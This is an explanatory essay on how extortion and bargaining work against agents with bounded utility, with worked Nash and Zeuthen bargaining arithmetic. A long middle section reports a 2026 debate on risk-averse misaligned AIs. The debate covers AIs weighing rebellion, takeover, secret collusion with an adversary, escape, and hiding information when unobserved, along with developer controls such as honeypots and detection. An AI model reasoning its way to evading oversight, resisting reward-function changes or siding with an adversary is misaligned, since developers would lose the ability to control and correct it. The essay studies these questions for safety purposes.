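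Baumann imagines that Bob has a PhD instead of money, and that Alice can annul it and erase his memory of it. She still can't extort him, because he has nothing she wants. A satiable agent could get part of this protection by giving away its surplus. If the agent with $130 gives away $30, it pays a $20 demand backed by an $80 harm only when it thinks the chance of punishment is above 25%, up from a threshold of zero. But it can no longer ignore a threat to destroy $20. If somebody uses that threat to demand $10, it now pays when it thinks the chance of punishment is above 50%.

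### Threats from far away

Some writers on decision theory also consider threats between agents that never have any contact. Two agents might be too far apart to exchange signals but still know enough about each other to predict each other's actions. One could then plan to create something the other hates unless it predicts that the other will do what it wants. When two agents do each other favours on the same basis, it is called acausal trade.

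In *Acausal trade*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong says that a utility has a "negative side" if somebody with no causal connection to the agent can lower it. He thinks that only agents with such utilities are open to extortion, though any agent can get a bad deal in a trade. An agent that wants only a few things close to home, such as a roof over its own head, has nothing to fear from such threats, because nobody in another galaxy can affect those things.

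But this agent is safe because its wants are local, and a linear agent that cares only about the dollars in its own vault is just as safe. A satiable agent can also be exposed to threats. Suppose it cares about the average happiness of everyone who exists, and happiness has an upper limit. Its utility has a maximum, but anyone anywhere can lower that utility by creating miserable people. Bostrom's cookie-loving AI is similarly exposed, because it cares about every region it can't reach.

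Satiability therefore helps against distant threats only to the extent that satiable wants tend to be local, as they probably do in humans. Our most satiable wants are for things like air, food and warmth, and when we care about something on the other side of the world, it is more often somebody's suffering.

### A long way to fall

A contented agent has more to lose than a miserable one. In *Change utility, reduce extortion*, Armstrong considers an extreme case, a friendly AI whose utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor. A hostile AI could gain great leverage over it by threatening an unlimited loss. Armstrong proposes picking a level of utility so low that the world would reach it only if some AI were deliberately making things worse, and having the friendly AI treat everything below that level as equally bad.

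Suppose the friendly AI has a utility of 100, giving in to a demand would lower it by 10, and the hostile AI threatens to lower it to −10,000 if the friendly AI refuses. The friendly AI does better by giving in if the chance that the threat will be carried out is above about 0.1%. If its utility has a floor at zero, it can lose at most 100, so this threshold rises to 10%. In ordinary circumstances the floor doesn't change its behavior, because its utility never gets near zero.

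Armstrong also offers a version in which the AI's utility is lowest exactly at the chosen level, so it can still rank the outcomes below that level in the right order. An extorter would then aim for that level and have no reason to go lower.

He presents this as a crude way to reduce the damage from extortion, and it would not prevent extortion altogether. Baumann notes the same limit in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, where Alice changes her goals so that she is horrified by platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob then threatens to make one. Carrying out the threat would do no real harm, but Alice may still give him her money to stop him.

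A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that the friendly AI's utility would still have no upper limit, so a threat to cap its future utility could be as bad as a threat of unlimited punishment. The commenter suggested adding a limit. The reply was that people would like the unlimited benefits, and a limit would almost guarantee they never got them. The commenter answered that, in that case, the extorter could let the AI prosper first and then threaten to take everything away. In the example above, the extorter would wait until the AI's utility had risen from 100 to 10,000, which would bring the threshold back to 0.1%.

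A ceiling on utility limits this strategy. If the AI's utility can't go above 100, waiting never brings its threshold below 10% for a demand that would lower its utility by 10. But an extorter who wants resources can still gain by waiting, because the victim's surplus can keep growing after its utility stops rising. Suppose the extorter can always destroy everything the victim has, and the victim thinks there is a 10% chance he will do so if it refuses. If the victim's utility stops rising at $100, it will pay up to $10 when it has $100, $40 when it has $130, and $110 when it has $200.

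The commenter added that prosperity might also help the victim resist. It does if the victim's surplus outgrows the threatener's power to destroy. The threatener who could destroy at most $80 kept doing better until his victim had $180, and then got nothing.

The commenter also thought that an AI that foresaw the threat might stop growing before it became worth threatening. A linear agent would lose utility by stopping. A satiable agent could stop at its satiation point without losing utility, but it would then have no surplus to absorb the harm if somebody threatened it anyway.

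### Harms without a limit

An upper limit on an agent's utility does not limit how bad things can get for it. The mother in the kidnapping example had a ceiling on her utility from money, but that ceiling did not reduce the harm to her daughter. Another satiable agent might care about such a harm without limit.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a case in which Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. If Bob is satiable in resources, his surplus would absorb the loss of his money, but it wouldn't make up for harm to the animals.

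The same essay considers moral views that cap the value of the good but not the disvalue of the bad. If such a view adds up the good and the bad separately, then once the good reaches its cap, nothing can make up for any further bad. Even if only a small share of the world's resources went to carrying out threats, most of the value of the future could be lost. An equal cap on the bad would not help much either, because Forethought expects that the future would then reach both caps and so be worth nothing at best.

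An agent that cares enormously about one harm can be easy to threaten even if it is hard to bribe. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a toy agent gets reward from cars but puts a heavy extra weight on keeping its reward function unchanged. It is highly resistant to bribes, but if the weight is too high, it spends a lot of its resources guarding against hazards as unlikely as giant meteorites. If an attacker threatens to modify its reward function unless it hands over two cars, it will comply even if the threat is not very credible.

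## The view that credibility decides: the 2026 dispute over risk-averse AIs

Elliott Thornley thinks that satiable AIs would mostly resist threats, because their developers can make more believable promises and threats than an outsider. He defended this view in the discussion that followed *Risk-Averse AIs*, published in June 2026. His main opponent was Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, who thought that such an AI would obey anyone who frightened it enough.

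### Why a credible offer beats a large one

Thornley and MacAskill start with an AI that has a goal its developers never intended, such as making paperclips, and that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its utility is linear in resources, the developers have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. If they have trained it towards constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with α = 0.01, an offer of $394 is enough, even if the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

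The sum is small because the AI's utility cannot exceed 1. Having $394 gives it a utility of about 0.98, so a 51% chance of $394 is worth 0.5001. A 50% chance of having the universe is worth at most 0.5.

By the same arithmetic, an outsider whom the AI trusts slightly less can't outbid the developers, even by offering the universe. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes these AIs as ones that "care more about credible offers than about big offers." Thornley and MacAskill expect the AI to trust its developers more, since the developers will have made public commitments and paid reliably in the past. An outsider may have no such record, and its message could be a test from the developers.

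The rule also applies to the developers. Suppose the AI thought the outsider had a 52% chance of paying and the developers had a 51% chance. An offer of $500 from the outsider would be worth 0.516, and no offer from the developers could be worth more than 0.51, so the developers could win the AI back only by becoming more credible.

### Threatening to leave the AI with nothing

Dai asked what such an AI would do if somebody threatened it instead. He began with an AI that values resources for their own sake, so having none is the worst outcome for it. In his example, a foreign adversary appears to send the AI a message demanding that it secretly help the adversary take over the world. If the AI doesn't try its hardest, the adversary will strike its data centers, destroying it and leaving it with nothing. If the adversary wins, it will protect the AI and keep it supplied forever. Dai thought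 the AI would obey, because obeying looks like the best way to avoid ending up with nothing.

Thornley replied that the developers can also leave the AI with nothing, and can tie that outcome to the AI's behavior more closely than the adversary can. They watch the AI closely, control its pay, and have a record of keeping their word. The adversary sees less, so it may spare an AI that disobeyed or strike one that obeyed. Bombing a data center is also more drastic than stopping a salary, and more likely to fail. And the message might be a honeypot, a test that the developers have disguised as an approach from outside.

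In this case the AI doesn't hand over any money. What it risks by giving in is that the developers find out. Suppose it has $800 and will end up with either all of it or none:

- If the AI refuses, there is a 10% chance that the adversary strikes. If it obeys, there is still a 4% chance.
- If the AI obeys, there is a 30% chance that the developers catch it and take its money. If it refuses, there is a 1% chance that they do so by mistake.

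Refusing gives the AI an 89% chance of keeping its money (0.90 × 0.99), and obeying gives it 67% (0.96 × 0.70), so it refuses. If the developers could catch only 5% of disloyal AIs, obeying would give it a 91% chance, so it would give in. Thornley's reply therefore depends on how well developers can detect help that the AI tries to hide.

A linear AI facing the same two outcomes would choose the same way. When an agent can only keep everything or lose everything, the shape of its utility function makes no difference, and it picks the option with the better odds. The view that credibility decides is most clearly right in this case. Satiability helps an AI resist only the adversary's promise of a reward for obedience. A large enough reward could tempt the linear AI to accept worse odds, but it would hardly tempt the satiable one.

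Dai also concluded from Thornley's reply that if the fear of losing everything is what keeps the AI loyal, its wages are only a small part of its motivation, and the developers are themselves a danger to it. They might leave it with nothing through human error, institutional decay or a change in politics. A 1% chance of this each year would add up to a 26% risk over thirty years. An AI that could escape with a 10% risk of getting caught might prefer to run that risk once. Dai compared the arrangement to seizing an object that a scientist treasures and threatening to destroy it unless he works for nominal pay.

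Thornley answered that the AI is in effect short-sighted, because it cares about little beyond its next $400. If it earns $10 a day, it gets that money in forty days. If the chance that the developers endanger the money is 1% a year, the chance over those forty days is only about 0.1%, whereas an escape attempt could fail at once. He preferred to compare the AI to a person who earns enough to satisfy nearly every want, perhaps over $1 billion a year, and whose employer will fire him if it catches him undermining it.

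This answer is more convincing for an AI that spends its wages as they arrive than for one that saves them. Thornley describes how little the AI cares about distant gains. But an AI with $800 in savings cares a great deal about losing them, and they are at risk for as long as the developers have power over them.

### Red paperclips and the two ratios

Many AIs would care about something besides resources, so they could face outcomes worse than having no resources. An appendix to *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. Its score is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. Each dollar lets it make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one, and its utility from a score of s is 1 − e^(−0.01s).

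This function has a ceiling of 1 but no floor. A world with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million. The AI would therefore give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that such an AI would not rebel in order to prevent every catastrophe itself, because it cares almost as much about making a catastrophe slightly less bad as about preventing it. If the AI has $394 when the 2,000 red paperclips appear, it can make 394 blue ones. This raises its utility from about −485 million to about −9.4 million, which removes 98% of the harm.

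They give an example with a 20% background risk of catastrophe. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success would cut the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but there is a 51% chance that it gets paid and can lessen the harm. That leaves a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe whose harm it can't lessen. Because this is slightly lower than 10%, the AI cooperates.

Dai adapted his threat to this AI. The adversary now demands the AI's help and says that otherwise it will launch red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth, for example by starting a nuclear war, so that nobody can ever make a blue one again.

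Thornley replied that the AI would try to minimise the chance of an unmitigated catastrophe. This requires two things to happen: the adversary carries out the threat, and the AI's attempt to mitigate the harm fails. The AI gives in when the chance of both is lower if it gives in than if it refuses:

P(execution if it gives in) × P(mitigation fails if it gives in) < P(execution if it refuses) × P(mitigation fails if it refuses).

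Dividing both sides by the right terms puts everything the adversary controls on one side and everything the developers control on the other. The AI gives in when

P(execution if it refuses) / P(execution if it gives in) > P(mitigation fails if it gives in) / P(mitigation fails if it refuses).

The left side is the adversary's ratio, which is how many times likelier the adversary is to act if the AI refuses. The right side is the developers' ratio, which is how many times likelier mitigation is to fail if the AI gives in. The developers influence this because their payments fund the mitigation, and they can stop paying a disloyal AI. (The probability that mitigation fails has to be the probability after the adversary has acted. Wages that arrive reliably in peacetime are no use if the attack also destroys the payroll.)

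For example, suppose one adversary can barely tell whether the AI has obeyed, and another can tell quite well:

| | Poorly informed adversary | Well-informed adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of execution if the AI refuses | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of execution if it gives in | 5% | 1% |
| Adversary's ratio | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that mitigation fails if it gives in | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that mitigation fails if it refuses | 20% | 20% |
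| Developers' ratio | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Unmitigated catastrophe if it gives in | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Unmitigated catastrophe if it refuses | 2% | 2% |
| What the AI does | Refuses | Gives in |

Both adversaries are equally likely to punish a refusal, but the well-informed one succeeds because it is much less likely to punish obedience. Thornley thinks real adversaries would be more like the poorly informed one, for the same reasons as before.

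His condition differs from the concession threshold, where a victim normally compares p, the chance of punishment, with p*. Here the possible harm is so large that p* is almost zero, and the absolute size of p hardly matters. If the well-informed adversary were a million times less likely to act in either case, its ratio would still be 10 and the AI would still give in. The credibility that matters here is therefore how closely the punishment depends on the AI's conduct, and that dependence can be strong even if the adversary is very unlikely to act at all.

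The developers can also raise their own ratio only so far. If the AI thinks that mitigation would fail 20% of the time even if it refused, the developers' ratio can't exceed 5. The proposal has a similar limit for instructions that make a catastrophe more likely. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI that is 90% sure of receiving and spending its pay in a catastrophe will follow instructions that raise the risk about tenfold. For a thousandfold increase, it would have to be more than 99.9% sure. Thornley and MacAskill say that the issue is therefore not completely solved when the risk starts out very low. The same problem arises with an adversary that almost never harms those who obey.

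### Harm that nothing can mitigate

Dai replied that the developers' ratio in his example is about 1. If the adversary launches a million red paperclips and then sets off a nuclear war, mitigation will probably fail whatever the AI did beforehand. The adversary then needs only a ratio above 1. Suppose the chance that the adversary carries out its threat is one in a billion if the AI refuses and one in two billion if the AI obeys. The adversary's ratio is 2, so the AI gives in.

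The AI can't dismiss these odds as too small to matter, because a million red paperclips would lower its utility by e^10,000, a number with more than 4,300 digits. Dai added that the developers could match the threat only by promising to launch red paperclips and destroy the world themselves, which he presumed no developer would find ethically acceptable.

Thornley suggested that developers adopt a standing policy of paying the AI extra if it produces credible evidence that somebody is threatening it. This would make mitigation less likely to fail if the AI refuses, and so raise the developers' ratio.

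With the paperclip function, the reward could be quite small. If the AI gets it before the adversary acts and turns it into blue paperclips that survive, every $100 divides the harm of a later catastrophe by about 2.7. A reward of $230 would offset an adversary's ratio of 10, $691 a ratio of 1,000, and $1,382 a ratio of a million. But the AI also has to trust the developers to pay in time. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that they won't, no reward can offset a ratio above 100. In Dai's example, it is also unclear whether blue paperclips would outlast the Earth, or whether the AI would still count them if they didn't. A developer who pays for evidence of threats also gives the AI a reason to fake them.

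Thornley also suggested that the developers could make smaller threats of their own, such as creating a few red paperclips if they catch the AI working for an adversary. The worst outcome would then be that both sides carry out their threats, and the AI would try hardest to avoid that. A small number of red paperclips would have a large effect, because each additional one makes a catastrophe about 1% worse than it already was, so 500 would make it 148 times worse. If the developers had an even chance of catching a disloyal AI, a penalty of 500 would protect the AI against any adversary with a ratio below about 75.

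His other idea was to test the AI constantly with honeypots, and commit to a tiny chance of creating red paperclips each time it gave in to a fake threat. Without this penalty, the tests wouldn't change the adversary's ratio. If 999 out of 1,000 threatening messages were tests, the chance of a real attack would fall by a factor of 1,000 whether the AI refused or obeyed. Honeypots without the penalty help when the AI's worst outcome is losing its wages, but do little when its worst outcome is vastly worse than that.

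Thornley was unsure whether developers would find these threats ethically acceptable, though he thought them less bad than threats that match the adversary's, because the harm would be small or very unlikely. He also thought the threats might be unnecessary, because an adversary has to know what the AI most dislikes before threatening it, and the developers might be able to keep that secret.

Dai's more basic doubt was whether an AI that feared red paperclips could have a CARA attitude to money at all. Suppose its enemies will fill the universe with red paperclips if they win an all-out war, and make none if they lose. Money is then almost worthless to the AI until it has nearly enough to win, and at that point each extra dollar is worth more than the last, so the argument that a small wage will satisfy it no longer applies. Thornley accepted this for an AI that sees no way to reduce the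 risk except by winning the war. He thought an AI was unlikely to believe this, and said that even a fairly small chance that money could mitigate the catastrophe would make the AI risk-averse again.

### AIs that are cheap to satisfy

Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, warned that others seeking power could easily win over AIs that need little to satisfy them. An outsider might do this through "remote incentives", without getting inside the AI project. Mallen raised the same objection to risk-averse AIs, saying that adversaries could easily manipulate them and seemed to have the advantage.

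Thornley asked why adversaries should have the advantage. Developers can see more of what the AI does, commit themselves publicly, and set up special channels in which they never lie to it. Once an offer reaches about $500, he said, a risk-averse AI hardly cares how much larger it gets. An adversary with almost no credibility could still win over an AI that isn't risk-averse by promising it enough. A linear AI would give up a guaranteed $1 million for a one-in-a-billion chance of anything worth more than $1,000 trillion, which presumably includes a galaxy.

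This is a good answer to a worry about bribes. Being easily satisfied doesn't make an AI easy to bribe if somebody it trusts more is already paying it. But Mallen spoke of manipulation in general, and an adversary can also manipulate an AI by threatening it.

The remote incentives could come from the future. Redwood Research suggests that a reward-seeking AI might help with a takeover it expects later, because it thinks the winners will reward it or suspects it is in a simulation that encourages this. Developers can compete with these incentives by promising to judge the AI's work later, when they have better tools and aligned AIs to help them. Anyone who can reward past conduct can presumably punish it too, so the AI may have to weigh threats from several possible futures. It will struggle to tell which threats would be carried out.

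Mallen's own proposal is to satisfy an AI's preferences in advance when they are easy to satisfy. Developers would find out what the AI wants and give it nearly everything they can easily provide, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. Redwood Research argues that this reduces what the AI could gain from disempowering them and makes it more willing to reveal what it wants. Mallen compares the AI to a hungry dog, which obeys a trainer who controls the food but is much less inclined to when the trainer can't see it or it has found food elsewhere.

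In his main example, an AI called Alex wants a high score in training, but it wouldn't give up a guaranteed 1 for any option with more than a 1% chance of a 0. The developers give it a 1 after every task unless they catch it undermining them, plus a small bonus for good work. They give up little by doing this, because Alex doesn't care whether they use the version of itself that the score would produce.

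This makes Alex hard to bribe, but it also gives Alex a full score to lose. If someone convinced Alex that refusing a demand would raise its chance of scoring 0 by more than one percentage point, it would give up any bonus to avoid that. It might also stop good work or hide information if it thought the developers wouldn't notice.

Developers also have to earn their advantage in credibility. Mallen points out that an AI may doubt its developers' promises because they have so much power over what it believes, and *Risk-Averse AIs* raises the same problem. Thornley and MacAskill also expect developers and users to make many fake offers to AIs, which will make the AIs trust real ones less. Thornley relies on honeypots, which weaken an adversary because its messages might be tests, but an AI that has seen many tests may start to doubt its developers as well. Thornley and MacAskill's remedies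 include keeping certain channels free of fake offers and setting up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests.

### Promises have a ceiling, but threats may have no floor

The argument about offers works because a larger promise can't make up for lower credibility. Whether a larger threat can depends on whether the AI's utility has a floor.

Suppose that it does, and that the AI's utility can't fall below the zero it gets from having no money. With $800, the AI has roughly 3,000 times as much utility to lose as any promise could add. A threat to take everything, with only a 1% chance of being carried out, therefore matters about thirty times as much to the AI as a promise of the universe that it fully believes. But the AI is equally sensitive to threats from its developers. Once somebody has threatened to take all $800, threatening something worse adds nothing.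 As Thornley says, what matters then is how likely each threat is to be carried out, and developers who watch the AI closely can make their threats the more likely ones.

If the AI's utility has no floor, a larger threat can make up for lower credibility. Suppose the paperclip AI has a score of zero, so that no number of blue paperclips could raise its utility by more than 1. A threat of about 2,100 red paperclips lowers its expected utility by more than 1, even with a one in a billion chance of being carried out. If the threat becomes a thousand times less credible, the adversary only needs to add about 700 more red paperclips to compensate.

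Thornley and MacAskill chose CARA partly because it puts an upper limit on the AI's utility. Without that limit, they say in *Risk-Averse AIs*, some possible payoff would always be large enough to make the AI rebel, however much the developers offered and however unlikely the rebellion was to succeed. But CARA sets no lower limit, so by the same reasoning some possible harm is always large enough to make the AI give in to an unlikely threat, provided that refusing makes the harm more likely and nothing can mitigate it.

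Developers could try to build in a floor like the one Armstrong proposed, but Thornley and MacAskill designed their proposal for AIs whose ultimate goals have gone wrong in unintended ways. They argue that developers can train an AI's attitude to money without knowing what it wants the money for, and they conjecture that this training would limit what the AI could end up wanting. But the AI that values money for itself and the AI that hates red paperclips both fit the same CARA function, and only the first has a floor. An AI's choices between sums of money therefore may not show how it would respond to a threat of something worse than poverty.

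An AI whose goals have turned out as intended may have another way to resist such threats. Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare, partly because the AI might drive humanity extinct to rule out a small risk of an even worse fate. They prefer an AI that wants to follow instructions within certain limits. For this AI, a catastrophe is an outcome in which it egregiously disobeys or breaks its limits. An adversary who demanded that it betray its developers would be asking it to cause such a catastrophe, and so would have to threaten something even worse by the AI's standards, such as altering it to commit many more betrayals.

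## How much a satiable agent gives up when the demand is negotiated

In the calculations so far, the threatener named a sum and the victim could only pay it or refuse. But many threats end in haggling, and someone who demands $900 may settle for $700. Both sides suffer if the talks break down.

Suppose a satiable agent with CARA utility (α = 0.01) and a linear agent have to divide $1,000, and both end up with nothing if they can't agree. The $1,000 could be a windfall, or it could be the satiable agent's savings, which the linear agent has committed to destroying if it doesn't get a share. The models below give the same division in either case.

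### Who concedes next

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that the side less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, restated this rule in terms of modern utility. An agent's willingness to risk conflict is the highest probability of breakdown at which it would still hold out for its own proposal instead of accepting the other side's:

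(utility of own proposal − utility of other's proposal) / (utility of own proposal − utility of breakdown).

This is the same concession threshold, with the gap between the proposals in place of the demand and the loss from a breakdown in place of the harm.

Say the satiable agent starts by asking for half of the $1,000, and the linear agent asks for $900. The talks might then go like this:

| Satiable agent asks for | Linear agent asks for | Breakdown risk the satiable agent would run | Breakdown risk the linear agent would run | Who concedes next |
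|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $900 | 36.4% | 44.4% | Satiable agent |
| $300 | $900 | 33.5% | 22.2% | Linear agent |
| $300 | $800 | 9.0% | 12.5% | Satiable agent |
| $230 | $800 | 3.9% | 3.8% | Linear agent |

The satiable agent has to concede first, even though it asked for only half. But it doesn't make all the concessions, because it cares a lot about its first $200 or so.

Under this rule, the agent whose proposal has the smaller product of utilities always concedes. To see why, let a₁ and b₁ be the utilities that agents A and B get from A's proposal, and a₂ and b₂ the utilities they get from B's, with breakdown worth zero to both. A concedes if 1 − a₂/a₁ is less than 1 − b₁/b₂, which rearranges to a₁b₁ < a₂b₂. If each concession is big enough that the other agent must concede next, the product keeps rising until no division has a higher one. Here the product is highest when the satiable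 agent gets $218 and the linear agent $782. Bishop (1964) notes in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* that Harsanyi had shown that Zeuthen's theory leads to the same settlement as the mathematician John Nash's.

### Nash's solution and the fear of ruin

Nash worked out his theory as an undergraduate, for an elective course in international economics. His friend Harold Kuhn recounts this in Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, and cites the goods in Nash's example, which include a bat, a ball, a toy and a knife, as proof of how young Nash was.

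Nash set out four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, without describing the haggling itself. Rescaling either agent's utilities shouldn't change the settlement. No other deal should be better for both agents. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't matter. If their positions are symmetrical, they should do equally well. The only settlement that meets all four conditions maximises the product of the two agents' utility gains, measured from what each would get if negotiations broke down. Because of the rescaling condition, a satiable agent can't get a worse deal merely because its utilities are small numbers.

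At Nash's solution, moving a dollar from one agent to the other raises one agent's utility by the same proportion as it lowers the other's. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, express this by requiring marginal utility divided by utility, u′/u, to be the same size for both agents. Kurz and Aumann (1977), in *Power and Taxes*, call the inverse, u/u′, an agent's "fear of ruin". It is the utility the agent would lose if negotiations failed, divided by its marginal utility of resources. Nash's solution therefore makes fear of ruin equal for the two agents.

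If breakdown leaves a linear agent with zero, its utility from x dollars is x and its marginal utility is 1, so its fear of ruin is x. For a CARA agent it is

(1 − e^(−αx)) / (αe^(−αx)) = (e^(αx) − 1) / α.

An agent with a fear of ruin of 500 will take roughly a one in 500 chance of losing everything in return for one more dollar. At an even split of the $1,000, that describes the linear agent. The CARA agent's fear of ruin is about 14,700, so it won't risk its $500 for another dollar unless the chance of losing it is below one in 14,700. The linear agent can therefore push for more. As money changes hands, the CARA agent's fear of ruin falls quickly and the linear agent's rises slowly. They meet when

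(e^(0.01x) − 1) / 0.01 = 1,000 − x,

which gives x ≈ $218 and a fear of ruin of 782 on both sides.

The linear agent cannot push the CARA agent below the Nash settlement. The teaching note *Nash Bargaining Solution* (2025) gives a test from Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson. Whenever one side would risk a breakdown to get more than the Nash settlement gives it, the other side must be willing to run the same risk to keep that settlement. Suppose the linear agent insists on $900. It gains only if the chance of a breakdown is below 13%. The CARA agent would run a risk of up to 29% to keep its $218 instead of accepting $100, so it can refuse the demand.

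### What each side gets in its own terms

The more there is to divide, the more lopsided the split becomes:

| Sum to divide | CARA agent gets | Its share of the money | Share of the utility it would get from the whole sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $44 | 44% | 57% |
| $1,000 | $218 | 22% | 89% |
| $10,000 | $457 | 4.6% | 99% |
| $1,000,000 | $921 | 0.09% | 99.99% |

Once the sum is large, multiplying it by ten gets the CARA agent only about $230 more. If the sum is $1 million, the CARA agent gives up more than $999,000, and the linear agent gets 99.9% of what it could have had. An even split would raise the CARA agent's utility by at most 0.01% of its maximum and reduce the linear agent's by almost half. If the money is a windfall, both can be happy with the negotiated result.

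If the money is the satiable agent's own, it would prefer not to have been threatened. Out of savings of $1,000, it pays $782 and loses 11% of its utility. A linear victim in the same position would pay $500 and lose half of its utility.

The result is even stronger when the agent can reach its satiation point. If an agent's utility rises linearly up to $100 and is flat after that, it gets exactly $100 of the $1,000 and gives up the other $900 without losing any utility. If there were only $150 to divide, it would get $75, the same as a linear agent, because an equal split would leave it below its satiation point.

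The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the CARA agent even less. It gives each side the same fraction of its maximum utility, here about 83%, which leaves the CARA agent with $175 of the $1,000. The split depends much more on α than on which solution is used. With α = 0.000001, the agent's utility is almost a straight line up to $1,000, and it gets within a few cents of half the money. If the two were dividing $10 million, it would get only 22% under the Nash solution.

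### When the other side becomes more risk-averse

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a player gains under Nash's bargaining solution when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. They assumed that the two sides bargain over outcomes that involve no risk, and that a breakdown is the worst result for both.

Replacing an agent's utility function u with k(u), where k is increasing and concave and k(0) = 0, makes the agent more risk-averse. Its fear of ruin becomes k(u) / (k′(u) × u′). Because k is concave and starts at zero, k(u) is at least k′(u) × u, so the new fear of ruin is at least as large as the old one, u/u′. At the old settlement, the agent's fear of ruin is now higher than its opponent's, so it has to give up some money.

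Rausser and Simon think people have read too much into this theorem. It applies only if the agent becomes more averse to every risk, and they show that the risks that matter are those involving a breakdown or something nearly as bad. Their clearest example is an agent that desperately wants an agreement but hardly cares which one. Suppose its utility rises steeply to 0.99 over the first $10, and then slowly, in a straight line, to 1 at $1,000. Against a linear agent it gets only $10. But it is risk-neutral in any gamble that leaves it with at least $10, so someone who saw only those gambles would take it for a linear agent and expect it to settle for more.

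For the same reason, what an agent can fall back on may matter more than how close it is to satiation. The agent with u(w) = 1 − 1/(1 + w) gets $31 of the $1,000 if a breakdown would leave it with nothing, but $414 if it has another $1,000 that a breakdown wouldn't touch. The CARA agent gets $218 in both cases, because its wealth outside the bargain cancels out of its fear of ruin, as it did from its concession threshold.

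Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, ask why attitudes to risk should matter when the settlement is a certain sum. They test this with the economist Menahem Yaari's theory of choice, in which an agent can dislike gambles and still value every dollar equally. When two such agents bargain under Nash's solution, making one more risk-averse doesn't change the division. This suggests that a satiable agent does badly because extra dollars mean little to it, and not because it dislikes gambling as such. But the point isn't settled, because Volij and Winter get very different results from a model in which each round of talks carries a real chance of breaking down.

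Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that risk aversion can also be an advantage when some possible agreements are gambles that might leave a player worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse player needs better terms to accept such a gamble.

For example, suppose two agents can make $50 from a smuggling run, but there is a 10% chance that customs officers seize the goods. In that case they make nothing, and one of the agents has to pay a $100 fine. Nash's solution gives that agent $31 of the $50 when the run succeeds if it is linear, and $35 if it is the CARA agent. If the same run would make $1,000, the linear agent gets $506 and the CARA agent only $237. The CARA agent therefore gets more than the linear agent only when the possible loss is large compared with what there is to share.

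The exception requires more than an uncertain payoff. In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014) study bargains in which one side gets a fixed payment and the other gets whatever is left of a sum of unknown size. Every possible agreement there is at least as good as a breakdown, so the usual result holds and a more risk-averse agent gets a smaller share.

The exception could protect a satiable agent if a threatener demands something risky from it, such as help with a crime. But if refusing would leave the agent with nothing, and that is the worst that can happen to it, no agreement can be worse than a breakdown in negotiations, and the exception no longer protects it. A threatener therefore has a reason to make refusal as bad as possible for the agent.

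### Choosing how bad a breakdown will be

In Nash's original theory, the breakdown outcome is given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the two sides choose it. Each side first commits to a threat that it will carry out if they can't agree. They then bargain as before, with the result of both threats as the breakdown outcome.

Even if both sides want to avoid a breakdown, their interests are opposed when they choose their threats, because any threat that improves the final settlement for one makes it worse for the other. According to John Harsanyi, in Kuhn and colleagues' seminar, Nash showed that the best threats are therefore like the best strategies in a game of pure conflict, where each side guards against the most damaging thing the other could do.

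In the example of Alice and Bob, pressing Alice's button would cost Bob $10,000 and Alice $500. If both are linear, they split equally the $10,500 they save by avoiding this, so Bob pays Alice $4,750 and ends up $5,250 better off than if she had pressed it. In general, a linear Bob pays half the difference between what a breakdown would cost him and what it would cost her. Threatening him is pointless unless carrying out the threat would hurt him more than her.

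None of this holds if Bob is satiable, with α = 0.01:

| What happens if they don't agree | Linear Bob pays | Satiable Bob pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost to her of $500 | $4,750 | $9,538 |
| The same, but it costs Alice all of her own $10,000 | $0 | $9,472 |
| Alice's button costs her $500, but Bob has hidden $400 from it | $4,550 | $9,142 |
| Alice's button costs her $500, and Bob presses his own button in reply | $4,250 | $10,512 |

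The satiable Bob pays almost as much when carrying out the threat would ruin Alice as when it would cost her $500. A bigger loss makes her more eager to settle, but Bob's fear of ending up with nothing outweighs that.

Hiding $400 from Alice makes the satiable Bob $396 better off, compared with only $200 for the linear Bob. This supports the idea that a satiable agent should use its wealth to protect a small core.

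Threatening to retaliate, however, can backfire for a satiable agent. Suppose that after Alice has wiped Bob out, he can press a button of his own that costs her $2,000 and puts him $1,000 in debt. If Bob's utility is linear in money, making this threat saves him $500. A satiable Bob fears debt so much that he dreads carrying out the threat more than Alice does, and he ends up borrowing $512 to pay her off, so he does better not to make the threat. A counterthreat helps him only if carrying it out wouldn't make him much poorer than Alice's attack already would.

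A Bob with a true satiation point of $4,000 would keep $4,000 and pay Alice the other $6,000, which he doesn't need.

### What the models assume

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash assumes that both sides are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each fully knows what the other wants. The CARA agent's $218 share of the $1,000 depends heavily on the last assumption. If the agent could convince its opponent that it had linear utility, it would get $500.

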